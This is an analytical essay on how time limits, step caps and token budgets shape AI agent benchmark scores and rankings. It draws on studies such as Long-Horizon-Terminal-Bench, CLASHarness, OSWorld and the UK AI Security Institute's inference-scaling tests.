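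Timeouts matter much less on Agents' Last Exam, which Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built from working professionals' past projects. Its tasks include simulating how plastic fills a mold and turning a recording of an orchestra into a printed score. Each run can last up to five hours, after which the harness stops the agent and the usual grading program scores whatever is in the output folder.

Only 3.8% of runs reach their time limit. These runs score 20.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.2 for runs that end earlier. Part of the difference is because harder tasks take longer, but runs that reach the limit also score lower within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels.

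| | Near-Term (easiest) | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that reach the cap | 3.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Average score of those runs | 39.2 | 17.7 | 1.3 |
| Average score of other runs | 48.6 | 25.9 | 7.0 |

A much longer cap could not change the overall average by much. The average would have risen by about half a point if every run that reached the cap had gone on to score 33.2, and by three points if every one had gone on to score 100. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, and found that about three-quarters came from missing knowledge or a wrong approach. More time does not usually help an agent that has chosen the wrong approach.

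The score of a run stopped at the time limit depends on what the agent has saved. Codex runs that reach the limit average 35.1, close to the 36.8 average for other Codex runs. Terminus-2 runs that reach it score zero, while the rest average 35.8. Codex agents may be saving usable files earlier, though these averages come from few runs. Saving early matters because many tasks give zero if a required file is missing. The orchestra task, for example, requires a printed score, a music file and a screenshot, so an agent stopped before the last export gets no credit for the first two.

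### Partial credit at 90 minutes

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, kept Terminal-Bench's format but made the tasks longer and gave credit for unfinished work. They divided each of 46 tasks into parts. The grading program gives part *k* a score *r*ₖ between 0 and 1, and the task's score is the weighted average

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

where the weights *w*ₖ are usually equal. A task counts as solved if *R* is at least 0.95. An agent that completes three of four equal parts before time runs out scores 0.75, where Terminal-Bench would give it zero.

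The time limit is 90 minutes, and most runs use nearly all of it. Li and colleagues tested 17 models and sorted 660 unsolved runs by how they ended. In 518 (79%), the agent was still working when time ran out. In 124, the agent had stopped on its own, and the other 18 failed because of harness errors. The strongest model, Grok 4.5, solved 28% of the tasks, and the average was 6.4%.

Timed-out runs earned average partial credit of between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model, so most were not a few minutes from success. Li and colleagues conclude that the ranking partly reflects how much an agent can achieve in a fixed time. They did not test a longer limit, so we can't tell from their results which of the 518 runs would eventually have succeeded. A score at a single moment also doesn't reveal whether an agent was making steady progress or had been stuck for an hour. For this reason, the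 successor benchmark, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, scores runs at repeated checkpoints.

The high share of timeouts also comes partly from how Li and colleagues built the benchmark. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on the tasks for 90 minutes at a time and adjusted the tasks until they were difficult but still possible in principle. They wanted tasks that a strong model would struggle to finish in 90 minutes, so similar models will time out on them.

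More time would not obviously solve the early stops. In 14 of them, the agent had reached a score of at least 0.75. On one task based on a legal case, seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. They had passed the checks they could see, but most of the credit depended on hidden tests with harder inputs. Kimi K2.6 tended to give up much sooner, with an average score of 0.11 when it stopped early. A time limit does not pressure an agent to stop before checking its work if the agent does not know the limit. These agents stopped because they had misjudged how much work was left or had given up.

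### The case for fixed limits

Cost is the most obvious reason to have a limit. An average run on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench costs about $11, so running 17 models once on every task costs roughly $8,400. Since most of those runs time out, doubling the limit could nearly double the bill. Buchanan and colleagues tried their longest limits on only some of their agents because of the expense.

The argument is weaker where most agents finish early, because a higher limit adds cost only for runs that would otherwise have timed out. On Agents' Last Exam, even a ten-hour cap would affect fewer than one run in 25.

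The other argument for limits is that they make scores comparable. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that limits standardize the computing resources behind a score. Without them, a developer could raise a model's score by letting it run for days, and readers would not know whether the model had improved. But a time limit standardizes resources only if the model runs at about the same speed for every evaluator. Two evaluators can use the same model and time limit, and the model can still do more work for the one with the faster provider.

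Evaluators do not always use the same limits either. *T1* (2026), a study of training agents for terminal work, replaced version 2.1's per-task limits with a limit of one hour and 60 turns for every task. According to Gupta and colleagues, the developers of the Qwen models publish Terminal-Bench 2 scores without the standard limits, while other companies keep them. These scores are all reported under the name Terminal-Bench, but an agent that needs 70 turns or two hours could score quite differently depending on the limits.

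*AlphaDiana* gives some evidence that the exact limit matters little. Zhou and colleagues tested three models on questions in mathematics, science and other subjects, using four systems for each model (direct answering and three harnesses). They allowed up to 9,300 seconds (2 hours and 35 minutes), then re-scored the same attempts at 17 lower caps, counting late answers as wrong. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark, at least one lower cap kept 99% or more of the original accuracy. The ranking of the four systems also stayed the same across the caps that met this standard for all of them.

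But that standard excludes the caps that could have changed the ranking. If no system loses more than 1% of its accuracy, only systems that were almost tied can change places. The original cap was also generous, since nine in ten attempts typically finished within 19 to 27 minutes. The result shows that an evaluator can lower a very generous limit somewhat without harm, but not that a tight limit leaves the ranking intact. The Codex comparison is direct evidence that a tight limit can create a large gap.

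Buchanan and colleagues considered testing agents at many limits to choose a separate one for each task, but decided against it because it would need many more runs and add another subjective choice. Their minimum of 1.5 times the reference solution's needs is easier to check, and they recommend also testing how much scores depend on the limit. That seems a reasonable compromise for a public leaderboard, where someone has to pay for every run. Evaluators would help readers further by publishing the share of runs that time out next to each score, because a pass rate of 60% doesn't show whether the other 40% were mostly wrong answers or mostly timeouts.

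## Computer-use and coding benchmarks with a cap on steps

Many computer-use and coding benchmarks limit the number of steps instead of the time. A step cap is easy to enforce because the harness only has to count steps and stop the run at the cap. The slow servers and downloads that cause timeouts on Terminal-Bench do not affect the count. A designer can also count the steps in a known solution and set the cap at some multiple of that number. However, a step cap does not account for how much an agent does in each step or how long it thinks beforehand.

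### What one step can hold

OSWorld, released in 2024, is a benchmark of tasks on a working desktop computer. Agents see screenshots and operate applications with a mouse and keyboard, so a step may be a single click. Renaming twenty files could take sixty clicks through menus but only one command in a terminal. A step cap therefore favors agents that know when to write scripts, which is a useful skill but a different one from using a graphical interface.

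*DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) extends OSWorld with 275 data-science tasks, such as computing a new variable from two data files and charting it. A task is rated easy if it needs one or two steps, medium if it needs three or four, and hard if it needs five or more. These steps are stages of the analysis, and each can take many clicks and keystrokes. With a cap of 15 actions, an agent would have three for each stage of a five-stage task, barely enough to open an editor, enter some code and run it. With a cap of 50, it would have ten. Agents may use any application that produces the right output, so how tight the cap is also depends on which one they choose.

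Even within one benchmark, equal numbers of steps can involve different amounts of activity. *SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had agents arrange, build and animate objects in Blender, a 3D-modeling program, where a single tool call can run a script that moves every piece of furniture in a room. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro and GPT 5.4 at medium reasoning effort each used about a third of their allowed steps, but GPT 5.4 averaged 19.9 tool calls per run, compared with 11.4 for Doubao.

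A step cap does not limit how much a model reasons within each step. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office and technical work on a computer, gave ten models the same cap of 20 steps. The models wrote between 50 and 448 tokens of reasoning per step. The average cost of a run ranged from $0.14 to $4.89, partly because the models' prices differ. A step cap gives an evaluator only a rough idea of what a run will cost.

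Harnesses can also differ in when they apply a step limit. SWE-agent, a harness for coding agents, applies its limit on model calls one request later than its simplified version, mini-SWE-agent, according to *Done, But Still Working* (2026). One request rarely matters, but it can decide a run in which the agent was about to submit its answer. Each reply may also have a length limit. In one experiment in the same paper, researchers asked a coding agent for a decision, but it began with its usual reasoning. Its replies were cut off before they reached the decision, so the researchers could interpret only 3 of 439 answers.

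### OSWorld's rising cap

Early OSWorld results typically used a cap of 15 steps. Later results used 50 or 100, as agents became able to use longer runs. In January 2025 ByteDance published OSWorld scores for its UI-TARS agent and Anthropic's Claude. UI-TARS scored 22.7% with 15 steps and 24.6% with 50, while Claude scored 14.9% and 22.0%.

UI-TARS led Claude on OSWorld at both caps, but its lead shrank from 7.8 points at 15 steps to 2.6 at 50. Claude gained 7.1 points without any change to the model. An OSWorld score is hard to interpret without its cap, because someone comparing a 15-step score from one year with a 50-step score from the next could easily mistake a gain like this for progress in AI.

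The right cap also depends on the tasks. OSWorld 2.0, the 2026 successor to OSWorld, tests agents on long-horizon real-world tasks, so a cap suited to the original could end many runs before the agent had a realistic chance to finish.

### CLASHarness at 20, 30 and 40 steps

In CLASHarness, an agent must complete a task even though other agents have given it wrong or outdated information. In one case, an expense system shows an old total of 850.00 euros, and the correct total of 725.46 euros appears only in a photographed receipt, which the agent has to open. Other tasks require the agent to undo a faulty change or release a file it has locked. The agent passes only if it meets every required check, typically about five.

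The benchmark has 600 such tasks. The reference solutions take 7 to 18 steps, with an average of just over 10, and the instructions give the agent a limit of 20. That is about twice the average, but some tasks leave little room for exploration. In 49 of them, the cap is less than 1.5 times the length of the reference solution, and 1.5 is the minimum ratio Terminal-Bench 2.1 uses for time.

Lai and colleagues ran six models on all 600 tasks with caps of 20, 30 and 40 steps:

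| Model | Pass rate, 20 steps | Pass rate, 30 steps | Pass rate, 40 steps | Runs that hit the 20-step cap | Runs that hit the 40-step cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 25.7% | 27.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.8% | 20.7% | 21.3% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.3% | 26.0% | 27.2% | 40.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5% | 23.5% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 0.3% |
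| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.8% | 19.0% | 29.2% | 66.8% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 89.2% | 44.0% |

When the cap doubles from 20 to 40 steps, Gemini 3.8 Flash rises from fifth place to first and Claude Sonnet 5 falls from second to fifth. The ranking at 20 steps partly reflects how few steps an agent needs to complete a task. Claude Opus 5 made about 12 model calls per task, while Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 32 with the 40-step cap.

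The clearest comparison is between Gemini 3.8 Flash and its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash. With a cap of 20 steps, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 7.5 points lower, which would suggest that Google had made the model worse. At 40 steps it scores 2 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. At 60 steps it reaches 30.7%, which is 3.5 points above Gemini 3.7 Flash at 40. The caps in this last comparison are unequal, but only 2.5% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's runs hit the 40-step cap, so it would still have scored slightly lower even if all of those runs had gone on to pass.

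Unequal caps also affect the benchmark's main results table. GPT-6 Astra is first with 28.7% and Claude Opus 5 is second with 25.2%, but GPT-6 Astra was allowed 40 steps and the other models were allowed 20. GPT-6 Astra used 26 steps on average, so a 20-step cap would have interrupted many of its runs. When Claude Opus 5 is also allowed 40 steps, the gap falls from 3.5 points to 1.7. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is not in the main table, scores slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra with the same 40-step cap.

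Claude Opus 5 passed 11 more tasks with a 40-step cap than with a 20-step cap, although only 3 of its 600 runs hit the 20-step cap. If the agent had worked the same way under both caps, the extra steps could have added at most three passes. The rest of the gain is probably random variation, since the standard error of the 20-step score is 1.8 points. However, an agent that knows it has 40 steps may also check its work more carefully. The experiment changed the stated and enforced limits together, so it cannot separate these explanations.

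### Useful work or a loop

An evaluator can find out whether a step cap interrupts useful work or ends a loop by raising the cap and counting how many of the interrupted runs now pass and how many still hit it.

The 20-step cap fairly clearly interrupted useful work by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Raising the cap to 40 steps added 98 passes, equal to about a quarter of the 401 runs that had hit the 20-step cap. The gain was larger between 30 and 40 steps than between 20 and 30, which Lai and colleagues attribute to the model's habit of investigating thoroughly before it changes anything. An agent that works this way has made little visible progress by step 20 but may need only a few more steps to finish. At 60 steps, only 3.3% of runs hit the cap and the pass rate had nearly stopped rising, so a higher cap would probably add little.

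Gemini 3.5 Flash shows more signs of looping. After the cap was raised from 20 steps to 40, 44% of its runs still hit it. Lai and colleagues found that the model spent many of the extra steps rereading files and repeating commands, while its reasoning grew from about 8,800 tokens per task to 23,200. The number of additional passes was only 11% of the number of runs that had hit the 20-step cap.

But the label "loop-prone" does not fit all of Gemini 3.5 Flash's runs. It passed 60 more tasks with the higher cap, a larger gain than four of the other five models made. The individual checks also suggest that the 20-step cap often ended its runs after it had investigated but before it had acted. When a task required opening a particular image, it did so 90.8% of the time, nearly as often as Claude Opus 5, but it passed only 17.6% of the exact checks on the content it produced, compared with 82.4%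 for Claude.

Reasoning effort seems to matter as much as the step cap for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At low effort, the model passed 13.5% of tasks with a 20-step cap, slightly more than at high effort with a 40-step cap. Its low score at high effort therefore does not show that the tasks themselves need more steps.

Lai and colleagues also use cost per solved task to tell productive work from looping. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, this cost fell from $4.44 at 20 steps to $3.50 at 40, then rose to $3.71 at 60. The marginal cost changed more sharply, from about $2.80 for each additional task solved between 20 and 40 steps to about $8 between 40 and 60. An evaluator could reasonably stop at 40 steps to save money, even though the highest score came at 60.

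Cost per solved task does not clearly show that Gemini 3.5 Flash loops. Lai and colleagues report a high cost of $8.69 at 40 steps, but $39.54 at 20 steps. The two figures were probably calculated differently, because together they imply that the longer runs cost less in total, which is implausible given how much more the model wrote. The repeated commands and the share of runs still hitting the cap are better evidence of looping.

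Another option is to grade only the parts of a task that the agent reached before the cap. On the checks that an AI model judged, Gemini 3.7 Flash moves from ninth place to third when unreached checks are excluded. This gives some idea of the quality of its unfinished work, but it does not predict what the model would score with more steps, because the parts an agent reaches first may be easier than the ones it never reaches.

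### Agents that stop with steps left

The cap explains few of the strongest models' failures. GPT-6 Astra failed more than 70% of the CLASHarness tasks, but only 1% of its runs hit the cap. It often ended a run without releasing a shared file or handing the work to the next agent. Both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 failed more than 58% of these closing actions by stopping early, with enough steps left to complete them.

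A second version of CLASHarness also shows that allowing more steps need not produce higher scores. Lai and colleagues used a different AI model to generate 600 new tasks from the same scenarios, and raised the cap to 30 steps because the reference solutions were longer. The new cap was about 2.5 times the average solution length, up from 2 times, but the tasks were harder, and all seven models tested scored lower than on the original version.

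SceneActBench gives more evidence that using more steps does not necessarily lead to a higher score. Its caps range from 30 steps for arranging furniture to 80 for rebuilding an animated scene, and the grader scores whatever exists when the agent stops or the steps run out. Claude Opus 4.6 used 83% of its allowed steps on average and scored 48.9 out of 100, while GPT 5.4 at medium effort used 33% and scored 48.7. Across all eleven configurations, scores tended to be lower when a larger share of the steps was used, with a rank correlation of −0.68.

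This correlation does not mean that extra steps hurt an agent. Zhao and colleagues ran each model once on each case and compared models that differ in many ways besides run length. A weak model may use more steps because it is struggling.

The scoring can also penalize agents only slightly for stopping early. In one SceneActBench task, the agent watches a cabinet or similar object open and has to reproduce the movement of its doors and drawers. Doubao moved 13 of the 391 movable parts and scored 59.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 moved 255 and scored 63.7.

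The grader measures the largest error among an object's parts and subtracts 100 points per meter from a starting score of 100. If no part of a cabinet should move more than 40 centimeters, an agent that leaves the whole cabinet shut still scores at least 60. Doubao's low step count doesn't show that it solved the task efficiently, because it received substantial credit for objects it had barely changed.

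### Grading a submission or the files left behind

In coding benchmarks, an agent can have a correct solution in its files without having submitted it. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real software problems that an agent solves by changing a project's code, and hidden tests check the result.

When the cap ends a coding run, the benchmark can count the missing submission as a failure or test the code as the agent left it. This choice can decide which agent ranks first. In an invented example, two agents each attempt 100 tasks with a cap of 30 steps. Agent A works quickly and usually submits. Agent B tests its changes for longer, so the cap interrupts more of its runs.

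| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions | 50 | 45 |
| Interrupted runs with correct code in the files | 2 | 15 |
| Score if only submissions count | 50 | 45 |
| Score if the files count | 52 | 60 |

Agent A wins by five points under the first rule and loses by eight under the second, although each agent's code is the same under both rules. The first rule penalizes Agent B for not declaring that it had finished, while the second credits it for solutions it was still checking.

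Counting only submitted work is the better rule if the agent will work unattended and other software will act on its answer. A company that automatically installs submitted fixes gains nothing from a correct fix that the agent never submits, so recognizing that the work is finished is part of the task. The rule is also appropriate if the instructions make clear that unsubmitted work does not count and the agent knows its cap.

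Testing the files left when the run ends is better if the aim is to find out whether the agent can write a correct fix, or if a programmer will take over from there. Terminal-Bench does this after a timeout. This avoids confusing a missing final command with an inability to solve the problem, but it makes the result depend on exactly when the agent reaches the cap. The agent may be halfway through an edit that temporarily breaks the program, or it may have damaged an earlier correct fix while trying to improve it.

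*Done, But Still Working* grades intermediate versions of an agent's code as well as the final one, which can show whether continued work improved the code or made it worse. However, a benchmark should not award the agent its best intermediate score, because the agent could not have used the hidden test results to choose that version.

A low cap can vary between runs. *More with Less* (2025) tests a rule that starts a coding agent with a small number of turns and grants one extension only if it needs more. This limits spending on easy tasks while leaving room for longer ones. With a fixed cap, evaluators can grade both the submissions and the files left behind without running the agent again, then publish both scores so readers can use the one that fits their purpose.

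## AI Security Institute tests: raising the token budget

Unlike a step cap, a token budget also limits how much an agent reasons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how scores change as that budget grows. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that agents solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the same holds in other fields.

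### Seven benchmarks and up to 100 million tokens

McFadyen and colleagues ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, which is related to SWE-bench Verified but harder, test software work. FrontierMath tests expert-level mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam asks difficult questions from many academic fields, and HealthBench Hard grades medical conversations against doctors' criteria. The study also includes earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, a set of 71 tasks and a single 32-step exercise. It covers 12 models in total, but no benchmark includes all of them.

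The budgets ranged from 5 million tokens for Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million for the long cyber exercise. They included everything the model read and wrote, including the conversation it reread at each step, so an agent with 100,000 tokens of conversation would use 10 million tokens in 100 steps. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, it replaced the earlier part of the conversation with its own summary when the conversation passed 130,000 tokens.

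A submission normally ends a run, but here the agent could submit up to 999 times. Without feedback, the harness replied only that it had saved the answer. With feedback, it told the agent whether the answer was correct, or how many points it had earned on HealthBench, and ended the run at the first fully correct answer. After any submission that didn't end the run, a message invited the agent to refine its answer or try a different approach. The run also ended if the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Each model attempted each task five times in each condition, but the cyber benchmarks used only the condition with feedback.

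To find out what the larger budgets added, McFadyen and colleagues converted the usual limits into tokens. Terminal-Bench limits minutes and SWE-Bench Pro limits turns, so they counted the tokens each of their own runs had used when it reached the published limit. They averaged these counts for each model and took the median across models. Terminal-Bench's limits of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours became about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens, and SWE-Bench Pro's 50 to 250 turns became about 0.5 to 16 million. Five times as many turns used about 34 times as many tokens, largely because the agent rereads an ever longer conversation. The conversion from minutes is less reliable than the one from turns, since a faster server would have processed more tokens in the same time.

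### Where scores kept rising

The table shows the average gain from the usual limit to the largest budget tested. Where the usual limit is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end.

| Benchmark | Usual limit in tokens | Largest budget tested | Gain beyond the usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
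| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gain on Terminal-Bench is misleading because it is measured from 7.3 million tokens, which corresponds to giving every task the longest limit, 3.3 hours. The median task gets 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this work, starts at 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks by 10 million, without specifying whether this means percentage points or a proportional increase. Either way, most of the improvement on Terminal-Bench comes between 1 and 7 million tokens, and on most tasks the benchmark's usual limits are too short for agents to use that many.

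McFadyen and colleagues found that all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at the largest budget of 10 million tokens, as were all ten on the 71 cyber tasks at 50 million. This result depends on their lenient test, which counted a curve as still rising if it gained at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens at the largest budget. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so a model could pass by gaining only 0.3 points from the last doubling.

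On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, which it can't do for medical advice. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam either, and scores there rose by 8 points even without feedback. McFadyen and colleagues also say the grader or the harness may have hidden an improvement on HealthBench.

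Some runs ended before reaching the token limit, so a larger budget would not have changed them. On SWE-Bench Pro without feedback, 92% of runs ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer, and 8% ran out of tokens. On Terminal-Bench, 34% ran out of tokens.

Splitting a token budget across several runs sometimes solved more tasks than spending it all on one. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, with the total fixed at each benchmark's largest budget, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 66% to 72% on Terminal-Bench, but by less than 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, the ten runs needed a total of at least 5 million tokens to do better than the single run, because each run needs enough tokens to make progress.

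The largest increase, from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, is probably partly luck. An AI model graded the answers, with errors that had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues expect these errors to cancel out because they go equally in both directions. That would be true of an average, but here the best of ten attempts counts, which favors attempts that were graded too high.

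*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) describes a similar pattern on open-ended tasks. Agents improved quickly at first and then more slowly, while human contestants kept improving. Eventually, a long agent run did worse than independent attempts using the same number of tokens.

### What newer models do with more tokens

McFadyen and colleagues asked whether newer models do better because they solve more tasks, solve the same tasks more reliably, or need fewer tokens. They counted a task as solvable by a model if at least two of the model's runs solved it. On six benchmarks (all except the long cyber exercise), newer models had more solvable tasks. They solved those tasks more reliably on five of the six and used fewer output tokens on four. Most of the progress at large budgets therefore came from tasks that older models could not solve, or solved only occasionally.

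Newer models also tended to gain more from each increase in the budget once they had begun to succeed. This pattern was clear on Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath and the 71 cyber tasks, but weak or absent on the other three benchmarks. A test at a small budget can therefore understate the difference between an old model and a new one on some kinds of task. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the benchmark.

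### Why a fixed budget fails the longest tasks first

AISI compared agents' token use with the time skilled people need, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. For each task, it took the fewest tokens with which any agent had succeeded. The relationship is approximately a power law:

*N* = *c* · *h*^*a*

Here *N* is the number of tokens, *h* is the human time, *c* is a constant and *a* is an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if *a* is 1, and five times as many if *a* is 0.7.

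Suppose, for example, that a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens.

| Time a person needs | Tokens needed, exponent 0.7 | Tokens needed, exponent 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.8 million | 0.5 million |
| 1 hour | 2 million | 2 million |
| 4 hours | 5.3 million | 8 million |
| 16 hours | 13.9 million | 32 million |

With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, an agent capable of all four tasks can finish only the two short ones, so it would score the same as an agent that cannot do long tasks. AISI found a real case in its long cyber exercise, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

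Human time predicts token use much less well for any single task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' time ratings for coding tasks with the tokens agents used and found a rank correlation of only 0.32. About 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. This is compatible with AISI's finding because these tasks cover a much narrower range of lengths than AISI's, and the comparison includes wasteful runs as well as the successes that used the fewest tokens.

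Estimates for very long tasks are even less certain. AISI writes that a one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. Its own exponents imply a slower rise, in which a 40-hour task needs only 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task.

### Time horizons at two budgets

Small token budgets cut off long tasks first, so they also lower an agent's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) that the agent completes with a given reliability. On its cyber tasks, AISI estimated that the best models had an 80% reliability horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

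The token budget grew twentyfold and the horizon sevenfold. If tokens had been the only obstacle, the power law implies that the horizon would have grown between 20 and about 70 times. The comparison is rough because the law describes the successes that used the fewest tokens, but it suggests that once the larger budget removed the token limit, the agents' ability became the next obstacle.

The budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI found that newer models gained more from a larger budget, so for models released over the past year the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the larger budget had multiplied every model's horizon by seven, the trend line would have moved up but kept its slope.

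To see how this happens, suppose an older model came out a year before the current best, with a horizon of 20 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and 48 minutes at 50 million. At the small budget, the best horizon would have grown sixfold in a year, from 20 minutes to 2 hours, doubling every 4.6 months. At the large budget, it would have grown 17.5-fold, from 48 minutes to 14 hours, doubling every 2.9 months. On the logarithmic scale conventionally used for horizon trends, the large-budget line would be 60% steeper.

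The low-budget figure in this example is close to a real estimate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, based on a budget of 2.5 million tokens. The institute's estimate was still 8 months in November 2025, and two later models were well above both trends. Anyone who uses such a doubling time in a forecast needs to know the token budget it was based on.

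A small token budget is useful because it leaves some tasks unsolved, so the benchmark can still be used to compare strong models. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents, quotes AISI's explanation that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates would be too high to calculate time horizons. But with the cap, the horizon partly measures how efficiently an agent uses tokens. High success rates also make the 14-hour estimate less certain than the 2-hour one, because the longer estimate probably rests on few failures.

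### The case for controlling cost

If a larger budget raises scores, a developer can move up a leaderboard by spending more. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) made this objection in *AI Agents That Matter*, before AISI's experiments. They retested three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with a simple baseline. The baseline called a model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until its code passed the example tests supplied with the problem. It was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents, one of which cost more than 50 times as much. They concluded that accuracy alone cannot identify progress, because simply retrying improves it.

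They proposed plotting accuracy against cost to find the agents on the frontier, those that no other agent beats on both. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) did this with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. The most expensive model was on the frontier on only one benchmark. On a web-browsing benchmark, two agents' scores differed by two points, though one agent cost $1,577 and the other $171.

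They also found that in 21 of 36 comparisons, setting a model to reason more did not improve accuracy. This is weaker evidence against large budgets than it seems, because the setting controls how much a model reasons at each step, whereas AISI kept reasoning effort high and let the whole run continue longer.

Reporting the whole budget curve answers much of the objection. Retrying uses tokens, so it moves an agent further along its curve instead of making it look better at the same budget. Readers can compare two agents at whatever budget they choose. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing agents at matched budgets, but few published scores allow this. Of the 61 published sources they reviewed for these benchmarks, 69% gave no token budget and 77% gave no time limit.

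A curve plotted against tokens still doesn't show differences in price. In the leaderboard study, a million input tokens cost $0.10 with the cheapest model and $15 with the most expensive. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when cost was measured in tokens, but in only one when it was measured in dollars. Prices also change. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, had fallen by 80% since its release. *AI Agents That Matter* therefore recommends publishing input and output token counts separately, so that anyone can recalculate the cost. AISI's curves combine the two, although providers usually charge much more for output tokens.

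Pacing could also distort the lower part of a curve. McFadyen and colleagues took their curves from runs with the full budget. If agents would have worked differently with a smaller budget, the curves may overstate the gain from a larger one. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

### Choosing a budget

Even with an accurate curve, where to stop also depends on what success is worth. METR suggests subtracting the cost from the value of the result. Suppose a solved task is worth *V* dollars and each doubling of spending raises the chance of success by *b*. The best amount to spend is then *V* · *b* / ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.69. If each doubling adds 5 percentage points, the best amount is about $14 for a $200 task and $144 for a $2,000 task.

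A company buying an agent can make this calculation for its own work. Someone assessing the risks of a model needs the upper end of the curve, since a well-funded user may care little about cost. AISI and the security company Irregular also suggest looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On the difficult cyber tasks they examined, this figure first fell and then rose as the budget grew.

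Measuring the curve is expensive. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks with 50 million tokens per run, or up to 27 billion tokens for one model. AISI's cyber runs with that budget cost about $10 each on average, so a full evaluation would cost around $5,000. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. Such short runs cannot reliably predict which new tasks a model will solve with more tokens, so they are better for ranking models than for finding their limits.

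Some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026). The institute has released a tool that stops adding runs once an estimate is precise enough. Stopping then saves money on results that are already clear and leaves more for long runs on hard tasks.

### Telling the agent when it is right

A larger token budget helps most when there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded. In AISI's tests, repeated submissions raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points when the agent learned whether each answer was correct and by 9.3 points when it did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether an agent eventually succeeded. An agent on Terminal-Bench can already run its program and see whether it works, which may be why the grader's verdict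 added little.

Some real work provides similar feedback on whether an answer is correct. A programmer may have a thorough set of tests, and software can check a formal proof. But a researcher working on an open question has nobody to confirm whether each new answer is right. For work without such feedback, the results with feedback overstate what a larger token budget would achieve.

The condition without feedback is also generous, because it counts a run as a success if any submission was correct, even one the agent later replaced. Someone using an agent usually receives a single answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where agents often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents kept their correct solutions. In a small pilot, using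 a model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

AISI's cyber tests showed agents whether they had succeeded, so the 14-hour horizon is most relevant to work where success is equally easy to recognize.

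## PaperBench, PostTrainBench and EdgeBench: whether agents use long limits

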